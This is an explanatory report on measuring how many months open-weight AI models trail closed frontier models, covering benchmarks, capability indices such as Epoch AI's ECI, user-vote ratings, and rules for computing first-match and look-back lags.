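# How far open-weight AI models lag behind closed frontier models, and how the lag is measured

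## Open and closed models, and what a lag in months means

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on a very large body of text and other data. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells the use of the model through a website or an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers). The strongest models have so far been closed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' skill at cyberattack since 2023, and according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the most capable models in its tests have consistently been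 closed.

Researchers usually express the lag as the number of months since a closed model could first do what the best open-weight model can do now. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 mostly fall between three and ten months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026, and AISI estimated four to seven months for cyberattack capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

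Much of the spread in lag estimates comes from the choice of method. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own published test results, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which use unpublished questions.

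### What downloading the weights allows

Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but the result is a set of files that are cheap to copy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined a model from another Chinese company, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It had to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same assessment by sending queries to a hosted service.

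A company that runs a model itself sends no data to the developer and pays only for the computing. It can also train the model further on its own material (fine-tuning) and rely on the model staying as it is. The customer of a closed service has no such assurance. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.2, its newest top model, in service only until 9 November 2027.

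Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some are too large to run at home. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open software, puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor twenty-three points below. Estimates of the lag are for the best open-weight model, whatever hardware it requires.

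The independence that buyers like also reduces the developer's control over the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, screen requests with separate filtering programs, ban users, or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this with a copy running on somebody else's machine. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI considers it often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Developers also can't recall a release, because copies keep circulating.

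Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developers publish. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* for systems that come with all the necessary code, data and parameters under approved legal terms. For weights on their own, it asks for the code that produced them and information about the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the data recipe. It also describes a fully open model from a Swiss public consortium, which released the weights, data and training code together.

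Open-weight models also differ in their licences, and Epoch AI separates those with no restrictions from those that limit certain uses or forbid commercial use. Such limits are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

These distinctions matter little for measuring the lag, because the relevant date is when people could first download a model with a given level of capability. They matter more for what other developers can learn from a release. Developers can use and modify a model if they have its weights, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data.

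### Who stood on each side in late 2026

The leading closed models in November 2026 were all American: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Most of the strong open models were Chinese. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) develops the GLM series, and DeepSeek develops the DeepSeek series. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model.

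Several companies release both open and closed models, so it is safer to apply these labels to models than to companies. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but sells Qwen4-Max only through an API. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark through an API.

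The gap between open and closed models is also easy to confuse with the gap between China and the United States. CAISI's eight months measures the gap between the countries, since its chart compares the best American models with the best Chinese ones. The two gaps overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, but they can differ. By Raschka's calculation, Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models on 3 December, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

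### Benchmark, frontier and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists answer correctly and most other people get wrong. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in public software projects. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond and 75% on SWE-Bench Verified. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of skill, so most estimates of the lag use an index that combines results from many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

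The frontier is the best measured capability of any model available by a given date, so it rises only when a new model beats the previous best. The closed and open frontiers are defined the same way within each group. On 3 December 2026, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the closed frontier was 368 points, reached by Claude Fable 5.2, and the open frontier was 337, reached by Kimi K3.1 Pro. This definition excludes unreleased models. Companies test models internally before release and hold some back for safety or competitive reasons, and Raschka points out that they may have reached these scores earlier in private.

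Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an input to training, whereas benchmarks measure the capability of the resulting model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 has a much higher ECI score (148 against 126) even though it used little more than a quarter of the compute. An open-weight developer can therefore match an older closed model's capability long before it matches that model's training compute.

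### Two staircases on one chart

Nearly every estimate uses the same kind of chart, with release date on the horizontal axis and capability score on the vertical axis. The closed frontier steps up each time a closed model sets a record and stays flat until the next one. The open-weight models form a second staircase, lower and further to the right.

Take an invented case. A closed model scores 100 points on 1 January, and on 1 April another closed model scores 120. The best open-weight model stands at 80 points until 1 July, when a new one reaches 100. Two distances can be read off the chart on that day:

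- The score gap is vertical. The closed frontier is at 120 and the open frontier at 100, a gap of 20 points.
- The lag is horizontal. A closed model reached 100 points on 1 January and an open-weight model on 1 July, a lag of six months.

If nobody releases anything in July, the score gap on 1 August is still 20 points, but the best open-weight model then offers what a closed model offered seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew in the same way, from 64 days on the day Moonshot published its weights to 93 days on 3 December, although the model had not changed. An estimate of the lag therefore needs a date, or a statement that it is an average over a period.

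Analysts can also disagree about which day of a flat step in the staircase to count from. In the invented case, 100 points was the closed record from 1 January until the end of March. The same scores and dates give a lag of three months if an analyst counts from the last day of that step instead of the first.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives both distances for a real model. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the score gap was nine points. CAISI, using different benchmarks, found GLM-5.2 roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, about six months earlier.

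The main reason to convert point gaps into months is that each index has its own scale. Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, and nobody can tell from those two numbers which gap is larger. Months provide a common unit, but the lag in months also depends on how fast closed frontier models are improving. A 12-point gap is a year if closed models gain one point a month, and four months if they gain three. The lag can therefore shrink while open-weight models fall further behind in points.

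### Who uses the figure

Governments want to know how long a dangerous capability stays under its developer's control. While only closed models can carry out a given kind of cyberattack, their developers can screen requests and cut off users. Once an open-weight model can do the same, those controls are permanently lost. AISI treats the time in between as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses, so the difference between three months and ten matters a good deal to defenders. The question became more pressing in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

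A buyer considering an open-weight model has to weigh the lag against privacy and cost. AISI calculated that one long test run, of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write), cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saving is not always so large. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an inexpensive closed model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

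A firm that needs only the capability of half a year ago may not mind the lag much, and some evidence suggests that many don't. In a 2026 developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 17% named insufficient performance as a difficulty, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. The lag also matters to investors, because a closed developer's prices depend on what the alternatives can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

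Forecasters treat the lag as evidence of how quickly frontier capabilities become widely accessible, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives as one reason for tracking it. The simplest forecast adds the lag to the date a closed model reached some level. If that date was in April and the recent lag has been four to eight months, a downloadable equivalent should appear between August and December. AISI cautions against using its estimate of four to seven months this way. The estimate describes how long open-weight models took to match closed models released up to February 2026, and AISI does not regard it as a prediction of whether they will reproduce the jumps in capability that came in April.

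## Choosing a yardstick of capability

When the lag is measured by comparing the best open and closed scores to date, the yardstick affects it only through how it ranks the models. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the score gap in points but not the lag in months. Two yardsticks give different lags when they cover different models or rank the same ones differently. A yardstick is useless where it gives models indistinguishable scores.

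Analysts choose among single benchmarks, indices that combine many benchmarks, and votes by people who compare answers.

### Single benchmarks

In early 2025 Epoch AI compared closed and open-weight models on two benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, led Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best open-weight model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the best open-weight model trailed the new leader on MATH Level 5, OpenAI's o3-mini, by only 2 points.

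Much of that change was real, since R1 was a far better model than Phi-4. But MATH Level 5 was also becoming too easy to separate strong models. OpenAI's small o1-mini had already solved 81% of the problems in September 2024, and the scores of two models that solve nearly all the problems can't be far apart.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models solve almost all of it. A saturated benchmark can hide a gap between models. In data that Epoch AI published with an early edition of its index, the ECI, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91%. On the ECI, which also draws on many other tests, GPT-4 was six points ahead. A benchmark can also saturate well below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version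 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, at 40% or more.

A test that is too hard also hides the gap. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school pupils, GPT-4 scored 1% and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 3%, even though GPT-4 was ten ECI points ahead. A lag calculated from these scores would wrongly treat the release of Llama 3.1-8B as the date when open-weight models caught up with GPT-4.

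The contest separates models very well in the middle of its scoring range. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 31% and its successor o1 scored 73%, a gain of 42 percentage points, while the ECI rose by about six points. From o1 to GPT-5, both at medium effort, the ECI rose by another nine points but the contest score rose by only 14 percentage points.

Chance also affects scores, because many benchmarks have few questions. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 49%. Both scores had a margin of about three points, so the test didn't show which model was ahead.

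Open-weight developers also catch up faster in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's first analysis found lags ranging from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI later tested whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test, compared with an average of four months on the general index.

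### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which adapts item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

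expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that point, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100%, as real benchmark results do.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. Take a model with an ECI of 140, which is 5.4 points below the difficulty of both:

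- On WeirdML, 0.08 × 5.4 = 0.43, and 1 / (1 + e^0.43) gives an expected score of 39%.
- On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 5.4 = 1.13, and 1 / (1 + e^1.13) gives about 24%.

A model that scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model ten ECI points lower should score 20 percentage points less on WeirdML and 48 less on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates similar models well, but models approach its maximum score sooner. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, frontier models go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI in about eleven months.

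To estimate a model's capability, we work backwards from its benchmark scores. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 40% on WeirdML, which implies an ECI of 140.3, and 30% on ARC-AGI, which implies an ECI of 141.4. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate is closer to 141.4, because scoring five percentage points higher by luck would raise the ARC-AGI estimate by about one ECI point and the WeirdML estimate by about two and a half.

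Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes in advance either, so the fit has to estimate them together with the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then used a standard least-squares routine to adjust them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the observed ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The method works only if the results overlap. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models released between them link the two, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They gave the routine no release dates or training compute figures, so the steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

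### Anchors and intervals

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, and on their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 has no meaning on its own, and one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

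Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the mean of those values, and the 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. The method also estimates separately how noisy each benchmark is. A model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and each other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

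These intervals are wide enough to matter when the lag is only a few months. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.3, with an interval of 144.2–154.3. That width equals more than eight months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. A later edition narrowed the interval to 145.3–148.5, or less than three months. The May intervals probably overstate the uncertainty in comparing any two models. For most recent models, they extend about three points below the score and seven or eight above it, which suggests a shared uncertainty about the scale that would shift open and closed models' scores together.

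Scores also shift between editions because each new result changes the whole fit. For example, o3 scored 144 in the early edition and 147 in May 2026, although the model had not changed. A measured lag is sound only if the open and closed scores come from the same edition.

A single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, however much data goes into it. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, their statistical model explained 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the bug-fixing test SWE-Bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. If open-weight developers concentrate on coding, for example, the ECI combines a short lag in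 coding with longer lags elsewhere.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions had not changed. Epoch AI warns that the index could understate the gap because open-weight developers seem to tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

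### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It averages a model's results on tests that are still hard for current models, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The average doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a point gained on a nearly solved test counts as much as one gained on a test that few models can do.

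As models improve, the firm replaces tests in the index, which can change a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. Scores from different versions therefore aren't comparable. yaroslavvb avoided this problem by using version 4.1 for every model, but that measures the models of 2023 with the hard tests of 2026. Those models all score near the bottom of the scale, where, as yaroslavvb notes, their order is mostly noise. This makes lags for the early years unreliable, as they would be with a single test that is too hard.

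The choice between the two indices changes the measured lag. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart of the lag using the ECI instead of the Artificial Analysis index and got a clearly different curve. The post suggests that the original chart went wrong because the index makes no logistic correction. That can't be the whole explanation if the correction comes after the test scores are averaged, because it then changes neither the models' ranking nor the lag. Correcting each test's scores before combining them can change the ranking, and so can choosing different tests.

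The indexes also differ in which models they cover. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the AI models that academic papers evaluate, relies on the ECI and could apply the Artificial Analysis index to only 55% of its 18,574 papers. But Artificial Analysis can be quicker to score new releases. It had a score for GLM-5.2 by 17 June 2026, while the redrawn chart omits the model because Epoch AI had not yet scored it.

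### Votes by users

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks people which answer they prefer. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From many such votes the site calculates a rating for each model, on a scale borrowed from chess. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

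A model with a 100-point lead over its rival should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. The curve that converts leads into expected vote shares has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, except that the ECI compares a model with a benchmark instead of a rival model.

As with the ECI, only differences between ratings are meaningful. Expressing a lead as a percentage of the rating is therefore misleading, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted vote.

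The scale has no maximum score and visitors keep asking new questions, so the test cannot saturate as GSM8K did. It can still stop distinguishing between models. If both models can handle most requests, the votes will depend on tone, length and layout, and an open-weight model that writes pleasantly may score as high as a closed one that is much better at difficult work. The ratings may be enough for someone who wants to know which model people like to use, but they are weak evidence of ability in hard mathematics or cyberattack.

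Ho and colleagues point out that votes also cost more to collect than existing benchmark results. Votes are hard to combine with those results, too. Epoch AI leaves rating-style tests out of the ECI because the index's formula requires scores between 0% and 100%. *Frontier Lag* checked its ECI results against arena ratings, but it found only 53 models with both scores.

### New tests for each era

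Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reject the idea of measuring capability on one continuous scale. They argue that benchmark makers design each test to separate the models of the day, and that developers work on it until it saturates, after which everyone moves on. A chart that used one set of tests for the whole history would therefore, in their view, measure most models with tests unsuited to them.

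They divide the history into three eras, with separate tests for each. For early scaling (2022 to 2024), they used GSM8K, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro and the short programming problems of HumanEval. For the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, the tests include the AIME mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam. For the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, they chose Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE. They ran most of the tests themselves, and served the open-weight models with the software and hardware in use when each came out. Within an era, the best result counts as 100, every other model is scored relative to it, and the composite is the plain average.

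This yardstick has much in its favour because its tests are neither too easy nor too hard for the models being compared, and they resemble what customers were paying for at the time.

Point gaps from different eras cannot be compared, because the tests were different and so was the model that set the value of 100. Llama-2-70B began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepSeek-R1 began 12.1 points behind o1, but these figures do not show that the gap shrank by two thirds.

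Lags measured in months can be compared across eras, and Cloutier and colleagues conclude from them that open-weight models take half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. This result depends on which closed model is counted as first. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months in the reasoning era. For the agentic era, Cloutier and colleagues count from the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable agent, and get 4.8 months, close to half. But open-weight models took 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time and scored higher on the article's own tests. With only three eras and one hand-picked starting model in each, the evidence for halving is suggestive at best.

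Cloutier and colleagues also chose the tests in hindsight. They say they based the choice on personal taste and popularity, and they don't treat the result as definitive. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

### Matching the yardstick to the question

The ECI is the best of these measures for tracking the lag over several years. It keeps old tests such as GSM8K in the fit because they still separate weaker models and connect them to stronger ones, so nobody has to decide when to switch from one benchmark to the next. It also has a stated margin of error and takes little work because it reuses existing results. However, its series starts in 2023 because Epoch AI has too few results for earlier models. Anyone who wants to date when open-weight models matched GPT-3, which came out in 2020, has to use individual benchmarks.

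A single benchmark is also better when the question is about one skill, provided that both the open and the closed models score in the middle of its range. A government worried about a particular misuse, for example, learns little from an index that also covers chess puzzles and creative writing.

The Artificial Analysis index suits a quick comparison of this month's releases, and the era method suits an investor who wants to know how long a new kind of product stays exclusive. Votes are the most direct evidence of what users like.

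When two yardsticks give different lags for an open model, the quickest check is to compare the closed models used as its match. The closed models that yaroslavvb and CAISI matched to GLM-5.2 were released about three months apart.

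## Calculating the lag from scores and dates

Once every model has a score and a release date, the lag is the difference between two dates. Most of the disagreement is about which two dates to use. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April 2026. Depending on the rule for choosing the dates, the same table of scores puts it roughly eight, five or two and a half months behind the closed models on that day.

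### First-match lag and look-back lag

The first-match lag for a given level of capability is the time from the release of the first closed model that reaches it until the release of the first open-weight model that does. The look-back lag for a given date is the time since the closed frontier was last no more capable than the best open-weight model available on that date.

The table of ECI scores that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate is enough to calculate both. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025. K2.6, which scores 151.6, was the first open-weight model to reach that level, so the first-match lag at GPT-5's level is 256 days, or 8.4 months.

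The look-back lag is the time from when the closed frontier passed K2.6's score of 151.6 to K2.6's release on 20 April 2026. The closed frontier passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The previous record was GPT-5 Pro's 150.2. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 157.7 in March 2026, and it still held that record when K2.6 came out. K2.6's look-back lag on release was therefore 153 days, or five months.

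For 256 days, only closed models offered GPT-5's level of capability. A buyer has to go back 153 days to find a time when no closed model was better than K2.6. The second lag is shorter because K2.6 beat GPT-5 by 1.6 points, which was enough to pass GPT-5 Pro too.

The first-match lag at GPT-5's level is fixed, but the look-back lag keeps growing and had reached 191 days, or 6.3 months, by 28 May. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the score gap but didn't affect the look-back lag, which is counted from the date closed models first passed K2.6's level.

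Both calculations need a release date for each model, and some models have more than one possible date. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's table lists both dates. When DeepSeek released the open-weight V3.2 on 1 December 2025, o3 was the earliest closed model with a higher score. V3.2 was 229 days behind counting from o3's release, or 346 days counting from its announcement. The release date is the right one for measuring what people could use, while the announcement date is closer to when OpenAI knew how to build the model.

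### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

By 28 May 2026, no open-weight model in the table had reached Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.5, so the first-match lag at that level was at least 191 days.

Unfinished waits like this can bias an average. If first-match lags are sorted by the closed model's release date, the newest closed models enter the average only if an open-weight model has matched them quickly. The lag then seems to shrink towards the present even if the true lag hasn't changed.

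*How far behind are open models* dates each lag by the release of the open-weight model. On most benchmarks it sets a threshold every five percentage points, then finds the first closed and the first open-weight model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025. The post records this as a lag of 4.3 months for January 2025. This method answers what the post calls the backward-looking question, which is how long ago closed models reached the same scores. The forward-looking question, how long today's closed models will stay ahead, can't be answered until open-weight models catch up.

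This method can give several quite different lags for a single release. On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to cross a threshold that a closed model had crossed about ten months earlier, which gives a lag of about ten months. But K2.5 also crossed higher thresholds that closed models had crossed more recently, so the model itself was less than ten months behind. On the ECI, K2.6 would give a lag of 256 days at a threshold of 150 and 153 days at a threshold of 151.

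The method also depends on knowing which model crossed each threshold first. Few benchmarks test every important model, so the post used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed sooner. If so, the post discarded the data point, though it overruled some of these rejections as too cautious. Luck is harder to correct for, and the first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true ability. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing and makes the lag look longer.

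### When an open-weight model counts as having caught up

Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, which is 0.06 points below GPT-5. If only an equal or higher score counts as catching up, the look-back lag that day was 243 days, because GPT-5 had passed 149.94 the previous August. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.27 points higher, it would have matched GPT-5 Pro and the lag would have been 140 days. No index is precise to a quarter of a point, so a rule that lets such a small difference change the lag by more than three months is too sensitive.

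Epoch AI therefore also counts an open-weight model as caught up when the closed model's lead could plausibly be chance. For the May estimate it tested this with a bootstrap, a standard way of finding out how much a result depends on the particular data collected:

1. Draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with replacement, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all.
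2. Fit the ECI again to this new set, which gives every model a new score.
3. Compare the open-weight model's new score with the new scores of the earlier record holders.
4. Repeat many times. If the open-weight model beats an earlier record holder in at least 5% of the resamples, it counts as having caught up with it.

The comparison is paired, meaning that both scores come from the same resample. Pairing makes a large difference because recent models probably share much of the uncertainty in their scores. It cancels the shared part and leaves only the uncertainty about the difference between the two scores. For example, K2.6's 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and overlaps with that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores six points higher and has an interval from 155.1 to 165.4. The overlap alone doesn't show that the two models could be level, because each interval includes any uncertainty they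 share.

Even so, the 5% standard is generous, because an open-weight model that loses in 94 resamples out of 100 still counts as level with the closed model. The test detects only statistically significant leads, so it can miss a real one.

The rule also gives a shorter lag when the data are noisier. If the difference between two models' resampled scores is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the open-weight model counts as level when it is no more than 1.645σ behind. That allows a gap of 1.6 points when σ is one point and 3.3 points when σ is two. An index too noisy to separate any two models would give a lag of zero.

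Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months under the 5% rule, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. Applying the stricter rule to the scores in the table gives a slightly longer lag of 7.0 months. Adding any flat allowance between 2 and 3.5 points to every open-weight score reduces that to about four months, so the 5% rule probably has about the same effect as an allowance of that size.

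The size of the allowance determines which closed record K2.6 has matched. The lag is then measured from the release of the next closed record.

| Latest closed record counted as matched | ECI | K2.6 behind by | Lag on 20 April | Lag on 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.2 | not behind | 153 days | 191 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 1.9 points | 130 days | 168 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 2.6 points | 74 days | 112 days |
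| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 4.3 points | 60 days | 98 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 5.0 points | 46 days | 84 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 points | 0 days | 35 days |

The first row applies the strict rule. Epoch AI's table does not include the paired comparisons, so K2.6's exact position under the 5% rule is uncertain. An allowance of 2 to 3.5 points puts it in the second or third row, which makes its lag on release day 130 or 74 days, depending on whether it counts as level with a model 2.6 points above it.

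Both rules are defensible. The strict rule counts small score differences as real, while the lenient rule decides every uncertain comparison in favor of open-weight models. The true lag on this index most likely lies between the two averages, so "four to six months" describes early 2026 better than "four months" does.

### Why figures from release days run low

The look-back lag grows by a day each day until an open-weight model passes another closed record, then drops. Under the strict rule, it stood at 173 days when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. GLM-5.1 didn't reduce the lag because it scored just below GPT-5. By 19 April the lag had reached 255 days, and the next day Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153.

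The lag reached its low points on the days K2.5 and K2.6 were released. It averaged 214 days from 27 January to 19 April, six weeks more than on K2.5's release day. If open-weight models pass a closed record at regular intervals, the average lag exceeds the release-day lag by half the interval. For example, if they do so every two months and the release-day lag is three months, the average lag is four months.

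yaroslavvb calculates the lag only on release days. The analysis includes an open-weight model only if it beat every open-weight model before it, which leaves 23 of the 324 models tracked. For a model released on date D, it finds T, the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high, and the lag is D − T. This is the strict look-back lag on the day of release. For recent models it came to between 2 and 3.5 months in June 2026, using the Artificial Analysis index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applies the same calculation to the ECI.

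These figures fairly measure how good each new open-weight model was when it came out. They understate how far behind users of open-weight models are on an ordinary day, including in the weeks just before the next release.

### Averaging over levels or over days

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. It is the average horizontal distance between the open and closed staircases across all ECI levels where both exist. This makes it an average of first-match lags, again with an allowance for noise. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, because the difference was not statistically significant.

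The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounds this lag to three months in its headline. The score gap, averaged over dates instead of score levels, was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is an average of look-back lags. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. Over the 148 days, the lag averaged four months and the score gap averaged 8 points (interval 7 to 11). As of late November 2026, Epoch AI listed no newer estimate of the lag on its general index.

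The two ways of averaging can produce very different average lags for the same releases. Suppose a closed developer sets a new record every January and July, and an open-weight model reaches exactly the same score three months after each record. The first-match lag is three months at every level, so the average over levels is also three months.

Averaged over days, however, the lag is only about three weeks. From April to June the open-weight model matches the closed frontier, so the look-back lag is zero. The next closed model arrives in July, and the lag grows to three months by October, when the next open-weight model brings it back to zero.

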